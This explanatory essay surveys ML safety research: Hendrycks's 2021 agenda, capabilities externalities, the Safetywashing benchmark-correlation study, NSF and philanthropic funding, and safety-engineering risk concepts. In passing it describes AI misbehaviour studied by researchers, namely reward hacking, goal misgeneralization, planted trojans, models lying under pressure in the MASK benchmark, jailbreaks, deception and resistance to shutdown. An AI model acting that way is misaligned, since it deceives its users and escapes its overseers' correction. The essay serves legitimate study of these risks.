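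Amazon's program can be seen as a failure of value learning because it learned what managers had done rather than what they would have endorsed on reflection. Teaching it that being a woman is no reason for a lower rating may not be enough to fix this. A language model that did well on ETHICS would probably reject that reason if it were written down, but Amazon's program produced no reasons. It attached a slightly lower score to certain words, and the pattern became visible only when people compared many CVs. Better moral knowledge in the model also would not have settled whether Amazon should automate the decision or who should check the results.

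## The ML Safety programme and the test of capabilities

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a 2021 research agenda, brought together Dan Hendrycks's work on ethics, robustness and anomaly detection. He wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, who was also at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the four presented their list of problems as a revised and expanded version of the list in that paper.

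Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML Safety as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare but extreme events, such as a financial crash. The agenda concentrates on problems that are likely to get worse as systems become more capable, or to become harder during the 2020s for other reasons. The 2021 definition is based on the purpose of the research, so it covers attacks and deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which the 2016 paper had defined by their cause, poor design.

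They gave several reasons for starting safety work early. Engineers built the early Internet as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully repaired it. Experts can overlook a mistake for years, as they did with a faulty nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map. Competition can also push companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

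### The four areas

Robustness means withstanding hazards. This is difficult partly because even familiar things have endless unusual versions. A self-driving car should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer holds upside down, and nobody can collect examples of every case. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted systems that handle extreme events better than people do, since people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They also wanted tests for failures like that of an assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination. This was an early description of what researchers now call goal misgeneralization. They encouraged work on attacks that make changes people can see and attacks that use methods the defender doesn't know in advance.

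Monitoring means identifying hazards, and includes anomaly detection, calibrated confidence and honest answers. Anomaly detectors should look for misuse as well as faults, because someone misusing a model has a reason to try something its operators have never seen. Monitoring also includes searching for hidden functions, which may be trojans or abilities that nobody planted. The larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic without being specifically trained to. Users of another model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request improved its pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed planting hidden functions in models to test whether detection tools find them, and developing ways to make a model forget a dangerous ability.

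The agenda divides alignment into five parts. The first, value learning, is the search for better measures of things like wellbeing, and the second is getting systems to act on those measures. The third is proxy gaming, the agenda's name for reward hacking. The fourth, value clarification, would use AI to help people notice mistakes in their own goals, perhaps beginning with a system that does well in a philosophy olympiad. The fifth, unintended consequences, covers harm that neither the designer nor the system was aiming for. According to the agenda, some of the companies giving AI systems their goals do not solely pursue the public interest, a problem that better measurement will not solve.

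Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. A reliable system is still dangerous if a hacker controls the computer it runs on, or if a badly informed leader decides how to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to find and repair insecure code. They also suggested forecasting tools for political and military leaders, an idea they called speculative. They cited the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were dependable and the danger came from misunderstanding and political turbulence.

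### Changes since 2016

| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Unintended consequences | Renamed, and widened to include effects such as feedback loops in recommendation systems |
| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming | Renamed, with robustness and monitoring as the main remedies |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; a few lines on checking claims that people cannot verify quickly | Less room |
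| Safe exploration | No heading; brief remarks on constraints and caution | Less room |
| Distribution shift | Rare events, anomaly detection and calibration | Expanded |
| Security and misuse, as related subjects outside the list | Attacks on models, detection of misuse, and cybersecurity | Added |
| Fairness, as a related subject outside the list | One of the values that models should learn | Added |
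| None | Trojans and unexpected abilities | Added |
| None | Value clarification and forecasting | Added |

The arrival of large language models explains part of the change. The 2016 paper illustrated its problems with a robot that learns by trial and error and can break things in the process. A model that learns to predict text breaks nothing when it guesses the wrong word, which is probably why safe exploration no longer had its own heading. The small amount of space given to scalable oversight is harder to explain, because people were already struggling to judge long answers from language models.

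The additions also weaken the programme's connection with accidents. A trojan in a face recognition system is the work of an attacker, and a stolen password is an ordinary security problem. Calling the whole programme accident research would therefore be misleading, although ML Safety includes most of accident-focused safety.

### The same list for existential risk

The main text of the 2021 agenda mentions catastrophes but contains no argument that AI could end humanity. An appendix that grades the importance of 12 problems on a three-step scale comes closer. The lowest grade is for progress that reduces the risk of catastrophes. The middle and highest grades both refer to permanent catastrophes, and the highest is for progress that directly reduces the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes". All 12 problems received at least the middle grade, and anomaly detection, hidden functions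 and proxy gaming were among those that received the highest.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, presented the same four areas as ways to reduce existential risk. Monitoring now included watching for new goals that emerge in a model, and alignment dealt with hazards such as dishonesty and the pursuit of power. Anomaly detectors might one day help reveal a deceptive AI system. The paper lists eight speculative hazards, including "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika were still cautious, writing that people often consider existential risk unlikely and citing some estimates below 10% for the next century.

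They thought writing on existential risk lacked a grounded discussion of how harm comes about, so they drew on concepts from safety engineering to provide one. They also designed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to complete about their own safety papers. Some of the papers that later included a completed sheet, such as *Representation Engineering* (2023), came from Hendrycks's own circle, so its use there is weak evidence of how other researchers received the idea.

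In the same year Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of forum posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, for people already worried about extinction. They recommended that readers follow the habits that had produced progress in machine learning, treat safety as a property of whole systems of people and technology, and avoid research that makes AI generally more capable. They explained that the 2021 paper had been for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk.

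This is a direct admission of the kind missing for the 2016 paper. It shows that at least one influential agenda said less about existential risk than its lead author believed, because he wanted to suit his readers. It does not establish the motives of his three co-authors. One of them, Carlini, had left extinction out of his 2019 list of reasons for studying adversarial robustness.

Hendrycks's explanation for leaving out his worry about extinction suggests that many academics in the field did not share it, or at least did not want to read about it in a technical paper. If most of them had privately shared it, he would have had little reason to leave it out. His omission is therefore not grounds for concluding that other robustness researchers were hiding the same concern. It is hard to tell why a particular person wrote a paper from the fact that it doesn't mention extinction.

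### Capabilities externalities

The advice to avoid making AI generally more capable arises because safety is hard to separate from ability. A more capable system makes fewer random mistakes, but it can do more harm if a criminal uses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. When safety research also advances general ability, Hendrycks and his co-authors call that advance a capabilities externality, by analogy with pollution from a factory. Their rule is that safety research should improve safety relative to general ability.

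One way to write the rule is to let b be the amount by which a safety score normally rises for each extra point of general ability. A method that changes safety by ΔS and ability by ΔC then improves the balance if

ΔS − b × ΔC > 0

Suppose b is 0.5. A method that adds 5 points of safety and 10 of ability gains nothing on this measure, since a company could get the same result by training a larger model. A method that adds 5 points of safety and no ability passes. A method that adds 12 points of safety and 10 of ability improves the balance by 7 points, but it also brings more powerful systems closer, so a person who fears those systems might still oppose it. The rule therefore has a relative form, which allows such work, and a stricter form, under which researchers should keep the externality itself small.

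### Measuring the overlap

Both forms require a way to tell safety from ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tries to provide one using data. Most of the team, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off general progress in AI as progress in safety. For most research areas, it sets out common arguments for and against working on the area, labels these arguments "dubious", and then examines the area's benchmarks.

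They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted more because its scores were more spread out. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. With B for the rescaled table and PC₁ for the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is

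(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56.

Next they tested the same models on each safety benchmark, arranging the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capabilities. This measure uses only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties it equals

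1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They also calculated correlations with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it, and usually got similar results. They measured the general ability of image models by accuracy on ImageNet. For calibration, they compared each calibration score with accuracy.

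| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises ordinary moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does less harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| BBQ, clear passages | It answers correctly when the passage contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | It doesn't fall back on a stereotype | −37.3% |
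| Discrim-Eval | It makes similar decisions about different groups | 33.2% |
| ANLI | It understands sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| ImageNet-A | It recognises photographs that older networks got wrong | 97.9% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | It resists small, designed changes to pixels | −41.8% |
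| Brier score, language | Its probabilities are close to the outcomes | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error, language | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with general ability. Hendrycks had led the work on some of these, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A. The ethics results suggest that a larger model knows more about what people consider wrong but doesn't necessarily behave better. Ren and colleagues offered this distinction as a possible explanation, but warned against relying on it without measurement.

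The two halves of BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, also gave very different results. In one half, the passage contains the answer, so the questions mainly measure reading comprehension. BBQ included these questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

Among robustness tests, scores on fixed sets of difficult examples correlated with models' general ability, while scores on tests that attacked the models' safeguards did not. This difference is easy to miss from the tests' descriptions alone, because people had defended both kinds as measures of robustness to an adversary.

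Calibration gives the clearest explanation of why two measures of the same property disagree. The Brier score measures squared error, as ConfidenceBench does for language models' stated confidence, so lower raw scores are better. With c for the confidence and a(c) for the share of answers at that confidence that are right, it splits into two parts:

E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

Only the first part measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Another model always gives 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, which is better, although its confidence is 15 percentage points too low. The ranking in ConfidenceBench therefore partly reflects how many questions each model answered correctly.

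### What a correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with general ability. This would be useful, but the correlation isn't enough to decide whether a piece of research is worth doing.

One reason is that the correlation may not be causal. Companies that can afford the most computing power may also spend the most on human feedback and safety testing, in which case safety scores would rise with ability even if ability did not improve safety. Results for base models, which have not yet had chat training, suggest this is not the whole explanation. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation with ability of 69.7% among base models and 81.2% among chat models.

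A high correlation also doesn't mean that a particular method works by making models more capable. If a technique added 10 points of safety to every model and changed nothing else, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation would be unchanged, even though every model was safer. To detect this, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers do so, but thought that pressure to report higher scores would eventually end this practice.

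Their case against scalable oversight has a similar weakness. They showed that models' scores on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and QuALITY, correlate closely with general ability. But researchers use these questions in experiments that test whether a person or a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Those experiments measure how much a given method improves the supervisor's performance, which a model's own score on the questions doesn't show.

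The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. CLIP and the conventional network that OpenAI compared it with were equally accurate on ImageNet but differed greatly on ImageNet-A, so Ren and colleagues' measure of general ability for images explained none of that gap. Correlations can also reverse over time. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited evidence that larger language models repeated more misconceptions. Three years later, the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample did better on TruthfulQA.

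With only 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 1% to 68%. The upper end matches the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several models came from the same developers and resemble one another.

Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is important, or even any good, as Ren and colleagues themselves pointed out. Random numbers would have no correlation with ability. Noise in a real test pushes the figure towards zero in a predictable way:

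observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

if the ability score itself has no noise. A test with a true correlation of 80% and a reliability of 0.25 would come out at 40%. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, had a correlation of only 28.5% in the 2024 study. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had found in 2021 that many of its examples were unclear or didn't properly express a stereotype, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor test.

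Some safety benchmarks correlate negatively with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −87.5% for a test in which models score higher by knowing less that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company can't raise that score by training a larger model, so the test is a poor tool for safetywashing. But a model that knows nothing would get an excellent score, so a benchmark like this is useful only alongside a check that the model can still do ordinary work.

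Researchers also disagree about what to do with properties that improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest leaving them to future models and working on problems that will persist. That saves effort if the improvement arrives in time and goes far enough. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases can still cause more harm than one that makes it in 10% if people give it more powerful tools or use it much more often.

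*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by many of the same researchers, followed their recommendation to design tests that separate safety from ability. It first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, so a model that is mistaken does not count as lying. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. This result supports the approach, but it is not an independent replication of the correlations.

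Ren and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research. They showed that some popular alignment benchmarks reward general ability, and that quick verbal arguments are a poor way to tell which ones do. They did not test whether theorists are right about power-seeking or resistance to shutdown, which those benchmarks hardly measure. Their conclusion shows how far Hendrycks's programme had moved from the methods of alignment theory, though it was still concerned with existential risk.

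### Does the line still exist?

Richard Ngo bases his claim that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning on how people have used it. One of his examples in *What just happened?* is WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, which Schulman was working on in 2021, the year of the ML Safety agenda. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that WebGPT counted as alignment because a model that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT later used many of WebGPT's ideas and much of its code. The case fits the complaint in "Safetywashing" that people confuse honesty with accuracy, though Ngo is relying on his memory of private conversations.

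Ngo distinguishes the "pragmatic alignment" he criticises from Hendrycks's Pragmatic AI Safety, and says he has no strong opinion on how much the two overlap. He also does not claim that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world. He objects that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, so a rule based on relative effects gives people too much room to justify what they already wanted to do. He favours research aimed at scientific understanding over a stricter definition of alignment.

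Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, partly agreed in a reply. He wrote that the distinction is not a natural one, because anyone who studies one subject soon has to ask questions about the other. But he took this as a reason not to avoid capabilities questions, since he thinks avoiding them is bad for science. He also argued that alignment research will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in their products are alignment problems. In his view, then, evidence that such research sped up AI is not enough to condemn it without an estimate of the good it did. Marks has a professional interest in the question, but he said he would reconsider his career if somebody showed that work like his had made things worse. Ngo replied that he didn't think anyone could make such an estimate reliably.

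Another reader argued that companies will fix the problems that hurt their products with or without help from people worried about extinction. On this view, such people should work on problems with no commercial value, and safety research that companies find useful is probably harmful by default. "Safetywashing" similarly advises leaving aside whatever larger models will fix. A further reply pointed out a gap in the reader's argument, because a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough to make the world wait for a solution.

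Following the rule also puts researchers at a disadvantage. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described a meeting in early 2023 where the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps. They published none of these ideas and went back to theory. Kulveit wrote that researchers get almost no credit for such restraint, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

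## Who paid for academic machine learning safety

The first large fund for AI safety research paid for both accident research and work on superintelligence. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy that Nick Bostrom was setting up with colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000 to work on aligning superintelligent systems, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for research on anomaly detection. A much smaller grant supported Paul Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

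Dietterich had already published benchmarks for anomaly detection in 2013. In a 2015 article with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, he doubted that a machine could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, and drew attention to software errors and cyberattacks instead. He later worked with Dan Hendrycks on ImageNet-C and Outlier Exposure. The institute therefore funded at least one person for work he was already doing, though he did not share the fear that had led the donor to give.

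Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1.2 million to the 2015 fund because it thought there were more good proposals than the fund could pay for. It became the largest private funder of research on risks from advanced AI, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Robustness grants and fellowships

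In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for Percy Liang and three of his students to work on AI safety. In 2021 it made a series of grants for robustness research. The largest, $1.43 million, went to Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, and smaller ones went to Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Tübingen. Open Philanthropy presented adversarial robustness as a way to make AI safer and counted the grants as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Mądry's interest in the subject predated the grant, since he had published his method of adversarial training four years earlier.

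Open Philanthropy also gave the US National Academies $309,441 for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments, and classed this ordinary engineering work too as work on advanced AI. It also funds people whose work is explicitly called alignment. One grant of $660,000 paid for research projects in a single winter round of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The two kinds of work had a common funder, though their researchers did not necessarily have much contact.

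Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students, which began in 2018, gave it more influence over people's choice of subject, because students often haven't settled on one, while a professor with a laboratory can take a grant and carry on as before. It looked for technical ability, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to one's research. Still, the fellows included Felix Berkenkamp, who studied safe reinforcement learning, and Lydia Liu, who studied fairness. Andrew Ilyas's experiment on adversarial examples came out before his fellowship began in 2019, and Hendrycks had been publishing on anomaly detection for four years when he became a fellow in 2020.

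### A government call for proposals

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic computing research in American universities, issued a $20 million call for proposals in February 2023. Hendrycks says the call followed a year of negotiation and would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned total. NSF's other named partner was Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give much of their money.

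NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for systems that are robust to extreme events and for ways to monitor them for anomalous behaviour. Robustness and monitoring are the first two areas of Hendrycks's ML Safety programme. The call also mentioned reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a good short description of goal misgeneralization, among the failures developers should prevent. The call does not mention human extinction. Its examples of high-stakes settings include medicine, criminal justice and finance.

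Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and say how they would test it. NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones, which had to include experiments on a real learning system. Applicants could rely on mathematical proof or experimental evidence, so they could follow the standards of either control engineers or machine learning researchers.

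NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. A team could have applied to make a car recognise when its pedestrian detector had become unreliable, but not to prevent crashes by making the detector more accurate. The wording concerned how a method improves safety, so a method that improved safety directly could still qualify even if it also made AI more capable. Hendrycks read the exclusion more broadly, as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities.

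The exclusion is a drawback if the aim is simply to prevent accidents. CLIP's robustness came mainly from a larger and more varied set of training pictures, and a proposal to collect such a set might well have failed NSF's test. The rule makes more sense if companies will pay for such improvements anyway and public money is scarce.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Hendrycks's programme treats as part of robustness. It funded that work separately, through a five-year, $10 million centre for secure machine learning announced in 2018. Leopold (2018) lists Stanford, Berkeley and three other universities among the collaborators. Berkeley later received robustness grants from Open Philanthropy. Research on attacks therefore had both public and private support, and the public support did not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

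### The funded projects

The first round, in October 2023, distributed $10.9 million among 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The table sorts them by the main subject of the summaries NSF published. Some would fit more than one row; the project on power grids, for example, also deals with distribution shift.

| Main subject | Projects | Work proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Control and supervision of machines | 4 | Princeton: a supervisor that steps in when a robot or car is about to do something unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley: power grids in rare events. Illinois and South Carolina: vehicles that adapt to unknown obstacles. Pennsylvania and Berkeley: trade-offs between risk and learning |
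| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State: safety guarantees based on the whole range of possible rewards. Pennsylvania: learning from logical specifications |
| Testing and verification | 2 | Virginia: a search for rare scenarios in which self-driving software fails. Nebraska and Augusta: verification of autonomous systems |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard: checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. UCLA and Illinois: safety constraints on generated sequences |
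| Anomaly detection | 1 | Wisconsin: detection of data unlike the training data |

Nine of the 11 projects continue the traditions of control engineering, robotics, verification and anomaly detection. The other two come closest to the language of alignment. The Harvard team, whose project title included "Near and Long Term", wanted to stop AI systems from straying from their intended behaviour. The UCLA team hoped to align AI with human values, but mentioned this alongside preventing discrimination and avoiding unexpected failures. None of the summaries mentions extinction or a permanent loss of control.

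The team behind one of the Pennsylvania projects planned to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. Engineers would write the order of tasks and the things to avoid in a logical language, then use visual examples to show the robot what counts as boiling water or spilling it. This addresses the old problem that many properties of a camera image have no formula. The robot would also check its own work. Before testing it in a mock kitchen, the researchers would look for situations likely to make it fail. Team member Dinesh Jayaraman said in the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that he hoped his mother could have such a robot at home within ten years.

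NSF planned another $10 million for a second round, with a deadline in January 2024. One of those awards went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech and Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell for another control engineering project. Vamvoudakis's share was $400,000, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) planned to test their methods with robotic cars in a scale model of a city.

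NSF has since archived the programme. The original call covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the archiving is not evidence that the foundation lost interest. Funded work continues, and the Georgia Tech award runs until September 2027.

### Similar work without the same donors

The American military paid for very similar research several years earlier. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017. It wanted evidence that a machine with learned components was safe before and during its use. Researchers worked on design methods, on monitors that check a system while it runs, and on safety arguments that engineers can update as the system changes. DARPA used the term "learning-enabled", which later appeared in the title of NSF's programme.

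Boeing supplied one of the test cases, an experimental neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aeroplane on the centre line of a runway. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator and used a program to search for weather, times of day and other conditions that made the aeroplane drift. In some conditions it left the runway. They worked out the causes and removed several of the failures by retraining the network on suitable examples. The Virginia project in NSF's first round proposed much the same cycle for self-driving cars, finding rare failures and then repairing the software.

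In Britain, the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity with roots in ship inspection, started the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018. The programme treated machine learning as the latest technology to need industrial safety engineering. Its best-known product is a 2021 guide to building a safety case for a machine learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a medical scanner, developers would have to show that the training data represent the hospital's patients and that the tests cover the situations in which a mistake could hurt someone.

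Some researchers received money from several of these sources. Rajeev Alur, who leads the Pennsylvania kitchen project, had helped develop a method for verifying neural network controllers with funding from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Vamvoudakis also takes part in a four-year, $6.7 million NASA project on aircraft that can learn and still make safe decisions, according to Georgia Tech. DARPA and NASA had reasons to want reliable machines apart from any concern about superintelligence.

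Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was also small by the standards of government science. GovCIO Media put NSF's AI spending in fiscal year 2023 at over $800 million, so the first round equaled less than 1.4% of one year's total. An academic who disliked the call had plenty of other places to apply, at least within AI as a whole.

### How the recipients saw their field

In February 2025 the grant holders met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. To broaden the programme's scope, the organisers invited specialists in learning theory and language models. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of the programme's investigators had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods.

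The participants defined safety in different ways. Some defined it by the states a machine must avoid, and others by how well the machine resists attack or whether people can understand its limits. They agreed that how serious a failure is depends on the setting. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care. Scale also matters, because a faulty decision program can make a whole fleet of cars drive badly. They discussed "avoiding catastrophic failures", but did not connect this with human extinction.

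They argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so academics need government funding to study it. This conflicts with the view that companies will fix whatever hurts their products, but both can be right about different problems. A chatbot that flatters people may lose customers, while a rare failure in a power grid may never affect a company's sales.

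The meeting's report shows some contact between the two lines of work. Four of its 16 references came from groups with a strong interest in catastrophic risk. Two were papers on poisoned training data by researchers at FAR AI, one was Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of tests for harmful answers, and the fourth was the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. The grant holders still gave trust in machines as the reason for their own work.

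### A donor's agenda or existing work

A donor can change a field without dictating any result. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that a close-knit community of funders, fellowships and online forums had built AI safety around its own priorities. In universities, the worry is that academics start by describing their work in a donor's terms, then gradually choose problems that suit those terms.

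NSF chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had limited power over its decisions. The two partners could observe the review, see unattributed comments and later receive the annual project reports, but their employees could not take part in any application. They had more influence before the competition opened, because they helped set its aims. Naming anomalies, extreme events and unintended objectives in the call steers applicants toward those topics even if the reviewers are independent.

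The award to Vamvoudakis and Malikopoulos shows how far this influence on language could go, though the wording changed much more than the research did. In their abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, they criticize traditional systems for being "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". Almost all of that sentence, including the quoted phrase, comes from the call. But the methods in the abstract are control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, which match Vamvoudakis's earlier career.

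Other evidence suggests that NSF mostly paid for work already under way. George Pappas, who shares Pennsylvania's other award with Nikolai Matni, had published work with Claire Tomlin on provably safe aircraft manoeuvres in 1998. Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, had helped develop a leading method for out-of-distribution detection in 2017. The kitchen team had worked together on safety at Pennsylvania's centre for trustworthy AI before it applied. NSF had also held a workshop on safe and trusted AI in September 2022, with an emphasis on formal methods (CPS-VO, *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, 2022).

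This does not rule out that donors steered the research. NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers with a different idea of safety applied and were rejected. Funding can also affect which existing projects grow and which students a laboratory hires, and these effects may take years to appear. But if the donors wanted control engineers to start studying superintelligence, the first 11 projects show little success.

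The same evidence raises the question of how much the donation changed. If DARPA, NASA or another NSF programme would have paid for these projects anyway, Open Philanthropy's $5 million achieved less than it seemed to. Its main benefits would then be bringing people together and making safety a respectable subject for a government call for proposals. The workshop is some evidence that it brought people together, but both benefits are hard to measure.

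### Funds that name alignment

Newer funds state their aims more directly. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, including attacks on language models and the detection of deceptive behaviour. That month Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. The Center for AI Safety provided computing power for the projects.

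The UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Its partners include Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, and OpenAI joined later. The institute says openly that it wants to keep advanced AI under human control. Government and private donors are therefore jointly funding catastrophe-focused alignment by name, a motive the NSF call had left out.

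The British fund also tries more deliberately to change what academics study. It offers specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science grants of up to £1 million to apply their methods to alignment. A complexity theorist who accepts one may have to take up an entirely new problem, which Pappas did not have to do when NSF funded him to work on safe control.

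## Safety-engineering concepts in the account of catastrophic risk

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. From 2022 on, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors used concepts from safety engineering to explain how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe and which kinds of research might help prevent one. Some safety specialists think AI researchers have borrowed the field's vocabulary but not its methods.

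### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika combined the three in their guide to analysing existential risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical company can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, which lowers the hazard, by building its plant far from towns, which lowers exposure, or by giving workers protective clothing, which lowers their vulnerability. The disaster risk equation writes risk as the product of these three terms, but the multiplication sign only means that they interact, so the equation doesn't produce a number.

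Hendrycks and Mazeika matched the four areas of the ML Safety programme to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure by identifying hazards, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can act on all three.

Making a model more robust works best when the hazard comes from outside the model. A robust classifier, for example, is less vulnerable to an attacker. But if the model itself is the hazard, making it more robust may not protect anyone, since a system with a bad goal would then pursue that goal more dependably. In that case, the monitors and reward models that people use to control the system need to be robust instead.

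A longer version of the equation divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika reasoned that this ability may be zero after a loss of control, which would make the risk infinite. Their reasoning is a good reminder that recovery matters, but if every existential hazard carries infinite risk, the equation can't be used to prioritize a hazard with a one-in-ten chance of happening over one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

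### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. If a system works with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine means 90% fewer failures.

For most products, there is a point beyond which more reliability isn't worth the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that existential risks are different because they "cannot be tolerated even once". If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the average wait before it happens is about 100 years. Adding a nine of reliability, from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the yearly chance to 0.1% and extends the average wait to about 1,000 years, and another nine extends it to about 10,000. The calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, which they acknowledged is a simplification.

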